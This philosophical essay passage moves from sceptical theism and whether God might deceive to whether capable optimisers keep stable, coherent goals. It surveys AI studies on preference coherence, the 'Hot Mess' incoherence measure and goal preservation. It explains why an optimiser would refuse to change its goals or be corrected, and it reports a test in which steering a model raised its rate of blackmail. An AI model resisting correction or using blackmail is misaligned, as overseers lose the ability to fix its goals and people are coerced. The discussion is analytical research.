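Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, applied this reasoning to what God says. If failing to see a reason for an evil does not show that there is none, failing to see a reason for God to lie does not show that there is none either. Wielenberg concluded that sceptical theists must either give up this reply to Rowe or accept that they cannot know anything they believe only because God has said it.

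Hudson accepts both sceptical theism and revelation, so he would like to avoid this conclusion. His example is the Christian belief that everyone who has died will rise again, which nobody can check independently. He grants that God is perfectly good and knows everything, that God has told people about the resurrection, and that they have understood him correctly. To know that the resurrection will happen, they would still have to know that God had no good reason to mislead them. Lying is usually wrong, but most people think it is sometimes right, for example to protect a refugee from the police.

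Descartes thought that a perfect God could not be a deceiver, though Ockham had allowed that God could cause false beliefs. In the *Meditations*, Descartes reasoned that wanting to deceive is a sign of malice or weakness, and God has neither. He needed this claim because he relied on God's honesty to show that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. Thomas Hobbes objected that a doctor does nothing wrong by deceiving a patient for the sake of the patient's health. Descartes replied that it is contradictory to suppose that God intends to deceive, but as Wielenberg points out, this only asserts what Hobbes had questioned.

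Hudson has further objections to the claim that God cannot lie. A ban on lying might not cover every kind of deception, since God could mislead people through dreams or miracles without asserting anything false. Quoting scripture cannot settle the matter either, because whether to trust scripture is part of the question, and quoting it would be like asking a suspected liar whether he was lying. Hudson also thinks it would be odd if people were allowed to kill an attacker to save innocent lives but not to lie to him for the same purpose.

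If Descartes was right that no reason could lead God to deceive people, they could predict his honesty without knowing his other reasons. An agent with a few absolute rules is easier for people who know little to predict than one that weighs every consideration. A farmer can rely on an agent that never floods valleys more than on one that floods them only with good reason, because he doesn't know all the reasons. But an agent with absolute rules will keep them even when breaking them would be better, so a perfectly good agent may not have any.

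Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson offer a weaker assurance. They admit that God might lie, but say that, *other things being equal*, he would tell us only what is true. *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013) objects that it is inconsistent to be sceptical about God's reasons for permitting evil but not about his reasons for lying. There is also a practical difficulty. To rely on what God says in a particular case, people would need to know whether other things *are* equal, and that is what sceptical theism puts in doubt. (*Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) replies to Wielenberg differently, arguing that his argument is less plausible than the one that sceptical theists use against noseeum inferences.)

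Hudson thinks the most promising reply compares God to a trustworthy friend. Before Hudson gave a talk, his friend Michael Rea handed him a drink and said it was rum and coke. Rea wanted the talk to go well, so he might have had a good reason to leave out the rum and lie about it. Even so, it seems Hudson could learn from Rea what was in the drink.

Hudson understands Rea much better than he understands God. He and Rea have similar minds, and he can judge fairly well how a drink would affect his talk. But he has no idea what is at stake for the universe if people learn the truth about life after death. Because Rea is less wise than God, Hudson can more easily tell when to believe him.

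The problem might also spread beyond religion. Bergmann replies that most of our knowledge does not depend on judging God's reasons. For example, a woman knows that she had eggs for breakfast because she remembers eating them. Ian Wilks answers that, for all the sceptical theist knows, God had a good reason to give people misleading common sense. Seigal (2010), in *Skeptical Theism, Moral Skepticism, and Divine Deception*, likewise argues that sceptical theists have no grounds for ruling out deception on the largest possible scale. But some philosophers think that a person can know something without ruling out every way she might be deceived. If they are right, the woman can know that she had eggs. This helps less with the resurrection, which she does not remember and can learn about only from God.

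Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, says that he was wrong to blame the trouble on sceptical theism, whose central claims are modest. He now blames two other things. One is the vast number of evils that nobody can explain, which suggests that people generally understand little of why God does what he does, a view he calls *opaque theism*. Opaque theism allows that people may know God's ultimate goals, just as an infant might know that her mother wants her to be healthy but have no idea why her mother is letting someone stick a needle in her arm.

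The other is that, according to Wielenberg, the Bible shows God deceiving people about the future. In the Gospel of Matthew, for instance, Jesus tells his disciples that their generation will not pass away before a series of events that includes angels gathering God's chosen people. Wielenberg thinks the most natural interpretation is that Jesus misled them. Many Christians would reject this part of the argument. Some say the events have already happened, and others say Jesus did not mean they would happen in the disciples' lifetimes.

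Wielenberg's argument is useful even to people who reject his reading of the Bible, because it shows that an observer can rely on either an understanding of an agent's reasons or the agent's record. If God had sometimes deceived people but they understood why, they could check whether the same reason applied again. If he had never deceived them, they could perhaps trust his record without understanding his reasons. Wielenberg thinks that people with neither kind of evidence cannot trust what God says about the future.

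An agent's good record is weaker evidence of how it will act when the observer does not understand its reasons. For example, an evil agent might hold up a dam for twenty years so that more people move into the valley before it lets the dam burst. An observer who didn't know its plan would see a perfect record until then.

### Whether "God exists" predicts anything

If nobody can tell what a good God would do, it is hard to see how anything in the world could be evidence for him. Swinburne argues that several features of the world are more probable if God exists than if he does not. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that God exists, and that a universe suitable for life has a probability of 0.5 if God exists and 0.1 if not. These two probabilities are called the *likelihoods* of the hypotheses. Learning that the universe is suitable for life raises her probability that God exists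 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 36%. Swinburne thinks that all such arguments together make God's existence more probable than not.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that likelihoods of this kind need independent support. Someone who finds a watch on a heath can say that a watchmaker would probably have made something like it, because she already knows what watchmakers want. She does not know this about God. She could assume that God wanted a universe with life, but if her only reason is that the universe has life, she has adjusted her hypothesis to fit the evidence. She could equally well have assumed that God wanted a universe of pure hydrogen.

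Swinburne can reply that he has independent support, because he derives God's goodness from God's knowledge and freedom and then asks what a good being would create. This is a fair reply if people can tell which worlds are good. Sceptical theists doubt that they can, at least when all things are considered. Hudson points out that the argument from a universe suitable for life assumes that God would probably create beings like us because a world with free creatures would be so valuable. A sceptical theist cannot assume this, because for all she knows our existence prevents some much greater good. Bergmann accepts that sceptical theists have to give up this argument.

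Sceptical theism therefore protects belief in God from some of the evidence against it, but also undermines some of the evidence for it. It may protect other beliefs too. In *Skeptical Demonism*, Morriston imagines someone who uses the same defence for belief in a perfectly malicious creator. When asked why such a creator would allow people to enjoy music, the believer could say that the creator has malicious reasons beyond our understanding. Morriston thinks the defence fails in both cases.

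Kremers, in *Natural Theology and Divine Freedom*, accepts for the sake of argument that the evidence supports God, but argues that it supports a rival even more. The rival is exactly like God except that it could never have acted otherwise. The argument has four main steps:

1. God could have acted otherwise, so he might not have produced the evidence we observe. The probability of the evidence if God exists is therefore less than 1.
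2. The rival necessarily does whatever it does, so it must have produced this evidence. The probability of the evidence if the rival exists is therefore 1.
3. God and the rival are about equally simple, so they are about equally probable before we consider the evidence.
4. So once we have considered the evidence, the rival is more probable than God.

For example, if each started with a probability of 10%, and the evidence had a probability of 50% if God exists, the rival would end up twice as probable as God.

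Swinburne would probably deny the third step. He thinks a person with a detailed built-in specification of how to act is much more complex than a perfectly free one. Kremers replies that the rival might not need a detailed specification, because reason alone could determine everything it does. Kremers also thinks people seem simpler the more predictable they are.

The second step is a bigger problem, because it treats what is necessary as certain to an observer. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who has not looked it up should give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Similarly, the rival's actions may all be necessary, but an observer who doesn't know what they are cannot assume that they include creating this universe. If she can think of ten equally plausible candidates for the universe the rival necessarily creates, she should give this one a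 probability of 0.1.

Kremers could avoid this problem by defining the rival as a being that necessarily creates *this* universe, which would give the evidence a probability of 1. But there would also be nine other possible rivals, each necessarily creating a different universe, and the original 10% would have to be divided among all ten. Each would start at 1%, so the necessity of its action would give Kremers's rival no advantage over God. A necessary agent is perfectly stable, but an observer can predict it only if she has some idea of what it necessarily does.

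### Predicting the result but not the moves

Observers can sometimes make good predictions about an agent much more capable than they are. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, whose next move he cannot predict. Yudkowsky can only guess which move is strongest, and he would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster. But if the two play each other, he expects Kasparov to win.

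His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He cannot tell whether she will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident they will get there. In both cases he knows the other person's goal and thinks they can achieve it.

Some readers were not impressed by this. One pointed out that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and ends up in the hole at the bottom, with no intelligence guiding it. Another replied that predicting the pinball only requires knowing how it is likely to bounce at each point, whereas predicting the chess game requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. This seems right, so the agent need not be intelligent. It only has to keep adjusting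 what it does until it gets a particular result.

This kind of prediction should work very well for an omnipotent agent, because the observer doesn't have to wonder whether the agent is strong enough, whereas Kasparov might meet a better player or fall ill. If an omnipotent agent wants a lake to survive more than it wants anything else, and the lake's survival does not depend on anyone's free choices, the lake will survive. Conversely, if the lake dries up, the observer can infer that its survival was not what the agent wanted most.

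However, the agent's power makes its methods harder to predict. A driver has to use the roads, but an omnipotent agent could get someone to the airport by moving the airport to her house. Knowing the agent's aim also isn't enough to predict its side effects. The farmer whose valley an agent flooded to help some beetles might have known that it wanted as many species as possible to survive. He would have been right to expect the beetles to do well, but he could not have foreseen the flood from that aim alone.

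The method fails if the observer is wrong about the aim. Suppose Kasparov is playing his eight-year-old niece and wants her to enjoy the game. Someone who expects him to win may be wrong, and his skill makes it more likely that he will lose in a way that looks real to her.

It also fails if the observer knows the aim only in very general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that sceptical theists also use chess as an analogy. A novice knows that a grandmaster wants to win, but may not see how some of the grandmaster's moves help. In the same way, the death of the fawn may contribute to some good that nobody can see. The novice can at least learn what checkmate looks like, but someone who knows only that God wants the best outcome may be unable to say what that outcome is, or whether it includes her own resurrection. A promise from God would tell her what to expect only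 if she could rule out his having a good reason to deceive her.

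## Whether powerful optimisers have consistent and lasting goals

Decision theorists usually describe an agent's aim with a utility function, which is more exact than "the best outcome", and suppose that the agent does whatever it expects to score highest. Such an agent is an optimiser. It need not be good or even sensible, since its utility function could depend only on how many species survive, or only on how many paperclips there are. AI researchers use this idea to ask whether very capable systems would have consistent goals, and whether they would keep them.

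### Preferences that run in a circle

No utility function can represent circular preferences. Suppose a musician prefers a cello to a harp, a violin to a cello, and a harp to a violin. A utility function would have to assign the violin a higher number than the cello, the cello a higher number than the harp, and the harp a higher number than the violin, which is impossible.

Such preferences can also cost money. Suppose the musician owns a harp and will pay £10 for any swap she prefers. She gives a dealer her harp and £10 for a cello, then the cello and £10 for a violin, then the violin and £10 for the harp. She has her harp back but is £30 poorer. After a hundred rounds, she would have lost £3,000. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

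She might avoid the loss by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make these three offers in order and leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she accepts the second offer and takes the violin, she will then pay to swap it for the harp, which would leave her with the harp and £30 poorer. If she refuses the second offer, she keeps the cello and is £10 poorer. She prefers the cello, so she refuses. Her preferences are still circular, but she has not paid this dealer for nothing.

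A dealer could not ruin an omnipotent agent by exploiting its circular preferences, because the agent could make as much money as it liked. But those preferences might still stop it from ever settling on one outcome. If it preferred a lake to a meadow, a forest to a lake and a meadow to a forest, it could keep changing a valley from one to the next, and nobody could live there.

### What the expected-utility theorem proves

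The best-known theorem about coherent preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the theory, uses four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
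- **Transitivity:** if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers L to M, it prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery that gives outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

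*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

For example, suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to a violin, 6 to a cello and 0 to a harp. A fair coin toss between the violin and the harp has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would rather have the cello for certain. It would prefer the gamble if the chance of the violin were above 60%.

The theorem does not show that any agent meets its four conditions, and it covers preferences only at a single time. An agent that wanted only forests on Monday and only lakes on Tuesday could meet all four on both days, so coherent preferences do not make an agent stable.

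The conditions are also easy to meet if we can describe outcomes however we like. The musician who keeps buying back her harp looks consistent if she values swapping instruments. An agent that fills a lake on Monday and drains it on Tuesday might assign the highest utility to that history. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites the philosopher Isaacs for the point that one can always fit a utility function to a set of choices. The function may still fail to predict the next choice. To find out whether an agent is consistent in a useful sense, we have to decide beforehand what sorts of outcome it might care about.

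### Whether capable agents will have coherent preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that very capable agents will look like expected-utility maximisers. Tarsney (2025) summarises the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*: agents that do not maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, as the musician is. Any process that makes agents more capable will penalise such losses, and so tend to remove the preferences that lead to them. Tarsney is sceptical, and refers to recent criticism by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

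Training or selection can only penalise losses that actually happen, so it may leave some inconsistent preferences in place. A musician with circular preferences about instruments could have a long and successful career without ever meeting a dealer who exploits those preferences. Similarly, training a system to play chess would do nothing to correct circular preferences about instruments.

An agent might also avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. Teresa finds neither Calcutta nor the opera career better, and adding one more performance of *Tosca* to the career doesn't change this. She might therefore swap the career with the extra performance for Calcutta, then swap Calcutta for the career without it, and end up with a worse career than she started with. She can avoid this just by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything worse than that.

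Tarsney's model leaves out this policy because it assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and ignores its past choices. Teresa's policy makes her steadier than that agent in one respect, because her past choices limit what she does now.

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest for an omnipotent agent, because such an agent can repair any loss that power can repair and doesn't need an outside process to select it. If its preferences are coherent, something else must explain why, such as Swinburne's claim that it follows its reasons.

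### Why an optimiser would keep its goals

A separate argument is that an optimiser would keep whatever goals it had. Tarsney traces it to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that some things, such as staying alive, are useful for almost any final goal. Keeping the goal itself is another, because an agent that stops wanting something will usually stop bringing it about.

Suppose an optimiser cares only about how many species survive, but could change itself to care only about symmetry. If it keeps its goal, 1,000 species will survive. If it changes, 400 will survive and there will be 5,000 symmetrical hills. It judges both futures by the goal it has now, so it compares 1,000 with 400 and refuses to change. An agent that already cared about symmetry would refuse to start caring about species for the same reason. The argument applies to any goal, good or bad.

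If the argument is right, an observer who knew the agent's goal could go on expecting the same kind of result, even if she could not foresee how the agent would achieve it. But the argument depends on several assumptions.

The most important condition for lasting goals is that the agent judges a change by its present goals. An agent that judged each future by the goals it would have *in that future* might decide to want everything to stay exactly as it was, because it could satisfy that goal immediately. The agent also has to understand that its goals affect what it will do later. Otherwise it might discard a goal by accident, as someone might delete a computer file without knowing what it was for.

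Whether an agent keeps its goals also depends on what those goals are. An agent that wants to do whatever the villagers want will welcome some changes in its more specific aims. An optimiser might also have a good reason to change a final goal. In the inflation example, an agent that cared only about welfare could produce more of it by starting to care about keeping its word.

The optimiser also has a different reason from Frankfurt's gardener for keeping its goal. She wants to go on caring about her garden, whereas the optimiser only wants the species to survive. If an omnipotent optimiser could ensure that the species survived forever, it would lose nothing by then ceasing to care about them. But an agent that can undo anything might later undo that protection, so it would have to keep its old goal or choose a new one that would never lead it to harm the species.

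Finally, the argument applies only to changes the agent can decide about. If its goals could change without a cause, as Bonnie Chance's nature perhaps could, its reasons for keeping them would not prevent the change. An agent with lasting goals may also still change its plans, as Kydland and Prescott's policymaker does.

Tarsney tries to make the idea of a convergent goal precise. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices leading to one of a finite number of outcomes. Because the number of outcomes is finite, the agent's utility is bounded, and it avoids the infinite gambles that troubled Jove. To represent ignorance of the agent's final goals, Tarsney gives it a random utility function. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function, and he rules out no range of functions in advance. Roughly, something is a convergent goal if an agent with randomly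 chosen final goals would probably have reason to pursue it.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but shows that the claim often predicts little, because many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. He thinks it is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power-seeking is one of them.

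An omnipotent agent has no more power to gain, so the claim suggests only that it would be reluctant to give power up. This reluctance would make it less likely to bind itself by surrendering some of its abilities, and people would have to rely more on its values.

### Intelligence without goodness

According to the orthogonality thesis, discussed earlier in connection with Hume, very intelligent agents need not have good goals, so goal preservation is not reassuring in itself. As Tarsney describes the thesis, a system might be extremely good at working out how to get what it wants without caring about human welfare, moral goodness or anything else in particular.

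Under the thesis, intelligence and goodness can still go together. A company might train a system to be both clever and kind, but making it clever would not guarantee that it was kind, just as teaching pupils algebra does not guarantee that they have good manners.

This seems to contradict Swinburne's view that knowledge and perfect freedom together guarantee goodness, but the two claims may partly be about different things. Intelligence in the orthogonality thesis is skill at finding means to an end, and a system could be very good at this while knowing nothing about what it has overriding reason to do. Swinburne could also accept that every AI system so far might have bad goals, since none is omniscient or perfectly free in his sense.

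Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent that knows every moral truth could want only paperclips. If Hume was right, it could. An omnipotent paperclip maximiser might then keep the same goal for a billion years, which would be very bad for everyone else.

### The "hot mess" study

Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI systems behave more consistently as they become more capable. Most of this work studies large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

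Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of such models look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* here means variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

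For example, suppose a kitchen scale reads 0.3 kg too high on average, so its squared bias is 0.09, and its readings have a variance of 0.03. Its total error is 0.12, and its error-incoherence is 0.03/0.12 = 0.25. A second scale reads 0.1 kg too high on average, so its squared bias is 0.01, and its variance is also 0.01. Its total error is 0.02, and its error-incoherence is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The second scale is more accurate and its readings vary less, but by this measure its errors are twice as incoherent.

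Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, which they describe as among the most advanced reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs and responded to questions designed to reveal dangerous tendencies. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

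On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent. A critic has suggested that the questions themselves may explain this, since a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem defensible than a short one.

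The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were less coherent, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers infer that the models learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

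Averaging several answers reduced variance but not bias. With o4-mini, the variance of the average was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Averaging ten readings from the first kitchen scale would likewise reduce the variance from 0.03 to 0.003 and leave the squared bias at 0.09, so error-incoherence would fall from 25% to about 3%. Averaging is harder with actions, because some, such as flooding a valley, can't be undone and repeated.

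Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is a system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Criticism of the study

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. The “Hot Mess” study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, an AI company. By its measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent despite making hardly any errors, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

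The essay also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. When the researchers tested the Gemma 3 family of models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

A reader's comment on the essay adds that randomness is sometimes the best policy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, gives her opponent nothing to exploit. Her moves vary even though she is clear about what she wants. The same is true of an agent that chooses at random between equally good options.

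One of the study's authors replied in the comments that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. He said that the study had not measured whether a model's errors within a *single* attempt were consistent with one another. The authors' revised summary refers to incoherence in *errors*.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, defended the measure. He said that AI companies already work hard to reduce the total error, and that the study is about the nature of the errors that will remain. If these are nearly all variance, a model that departs from its intended goal on one attempt is unlikely to pursue the same unintended goal on the next. He made an exception for models that developers have trained towards the wrong goal.

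This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that we can learn little about stability from the measure. Bias is distance from a target that the researchers chose. A model that steadily pursued some goal of its own would have high bias and low variance, while one that always did what the researchers intended would have no bias and no variance. An agent could have perfectly stable values and still get a high score if its few mistakes were unsystematic.

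The study also includes an earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein. Some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, while others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Another comment on the essay points out that the survey questions conflated two ideas, having one simple goal and not working against oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than a company, but this doesn't mean the company is undermining itself. A person who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution does undermine herself, however many other interests she has. Only the second idea matters for stability, since a stable agent can value many things.

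### Whether preferences grow more consistent with capability

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models directly for circular preferences. They asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then checked whether the choices within groups of three outcomes ran in a circle.

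A model that chose at random between each pair of three options would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. More capable models also expressed their preferences more decisively, and a utility function fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

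The models in that study only stated their preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including more recent ones such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made them carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones tended to have fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67).

Part of this may simply be because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, which can produce circular choices if the order is random. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest habits of this kind, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For tasks taken from people's jobs, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues think the habit should still count as incoherence, whatever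 causes the circular choices. That is fair for judging whether a model's choices are reliable, but not for judging whether it has consistent values underneath.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few circular preferences. Its transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for the largest Llama model and OpenAI's most advanced models. But some models were so biased towards particular labels or positions that they did badly on other conditions of rational choice.

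Ajayi and colleagues used a more demanding test. If an agent prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first when the first has more of what makes it good. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A ladder might start with a treaty that protects a few species badly and end with one that protects many species well. A consistent agent should choose the treaty at least as often each time it improves. The researchers counted a comparison as consistent only if this held at every step.

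On average, the 16 model configurations passed only 59.5% of the time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, passed 80.1%. When asked to compare two versions of an outcome directly, models agreed with the researchers' order about 97% of the time, so the failures were not caused by misjudging which version was better.

Coherence also did not rise steadily with size. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

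| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **Nano (smallest)** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| **Standard (largest)** | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three models, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The middle-sized GPT model did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the process companies use to make small models from large ones may make the small ones more coherent, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

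These results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they appear to. A ladder has six steps, and a dip at any one of them makes it fail. If each step independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, all six would do so only about 61% of the time (0.92⁶). A model can therefore be right on most steps and still fail many ladders. A dip still matters, because it can make a model's preferences circular. For example, a model might prefer a treaty to a rival plan, the rival plan to an improved treaty, and the improved treaty to the original.

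The failures also varied by topic. With reasoning off, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 38% of the time on those about personal freedom. With reasoning on, the pass rate rose to 89% for life and species but was 39% for personal freedom. A model might therefore be fairly dependable in protecting species but erratic in protecting people's freedom.

### One character or several

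Circular choices can come from random noise, but they can also come from combining several consistent rankings. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday. The first ranks the sea above the mountains and the mountains above the city. The second ranks the mountains above the city and the city above the sea. The third ranks the city above the sea and the sea above the mountains. If they vote on each pair, the sea beats the mountains, the mountains beat the city and the city beats the sea, each by two votes to one, so the group's choices are circular even though each friend's ranking is consistent.

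In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that language models may resemble such a group. They repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and people in the path of a runaway car. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found that no single ranking with random noise could explain the choices, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

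Chawla and colleagues then fitted their own model, in which each choice comes from one of several rankings. It often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, it needed the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings for one version of DeepSeek-R1, about 2.6 for human choosers, and only one for Gemma 4. The researchers claim only that the language models behave *as if* they had several rankings, not that the rankings exist inside them.

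If a model's answers come from a mix of different rankings, a low average rate of circular preferences could hide a lack of consistent character. Someone who asks the model for advice gets one answer, which may come from any of the rankings. An agent that alternated between kindness and a love of symmetry would be similar. An observer might learn over many years how often each motive guided the agent, but a villager who needed help today would not know which one would determine its response.

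An optimiser needs consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models give fit together. For example, if a model gives a train a 50% chance of being late, and a passenger an 80% chance of missing a concert if it is late and a 20% chance if it is on time, her overall chance of missing it must be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. An answer of 0.7 would be inconsistent. Coherence varied by a factor of about 4.5 among seven leading models. Persistent incoherence was a sign that the model was wrong, and was unrelated to how long the model had reasoned. An agent with incoherent beliefs could keep the same goal and still act inconsistently, because it would misjudge how to achieve it.

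### Trained, limited and open to change

These findings are only indirect evidence about an omnipotent agent, partly because developers often train language models to be consistent. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes training that teaches models to respond in the same way to questions that differ only in some irrelevant detail, and other training that gives them a steadier character. If capable models are more coherent, this may partly be because their developers wanted them to be. Nobody trains an omnipotent agent, so it would need some other source of consistency.

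Language models also make mistakes because they are limited. They misread questions, lose track of long tasks and sometimes guess. An omniscient and omnipotent agent would do none of these things, so its behaviour would not vary for lack of ability. It could still vary if its aims conflicted, because more power does not make an agent want only one thing.

The largest difference is that people can change a language model. Mazeika and colleagues altered one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new situations. A model's behaviour can also change without anyone rewriting its goals. Jhaveri and colleagues report that when researchers strengthened a pattern inside a model that corresponds to desperation, the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario rose from 22% to 72%. They also report that the characters models adopt tend to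 drift over long conversations.

A language model may have a reason to keep its goals but be unable to stop its developers from changing them. An omnipotent agent could prevent such changes, so its goals might last much longer. But outside interference also lets people correct a system whose goals have gone wrong. If an omnipotent agent's goals changed for the worse, nobody could change them back unless the agent, with its new goals, agreed.
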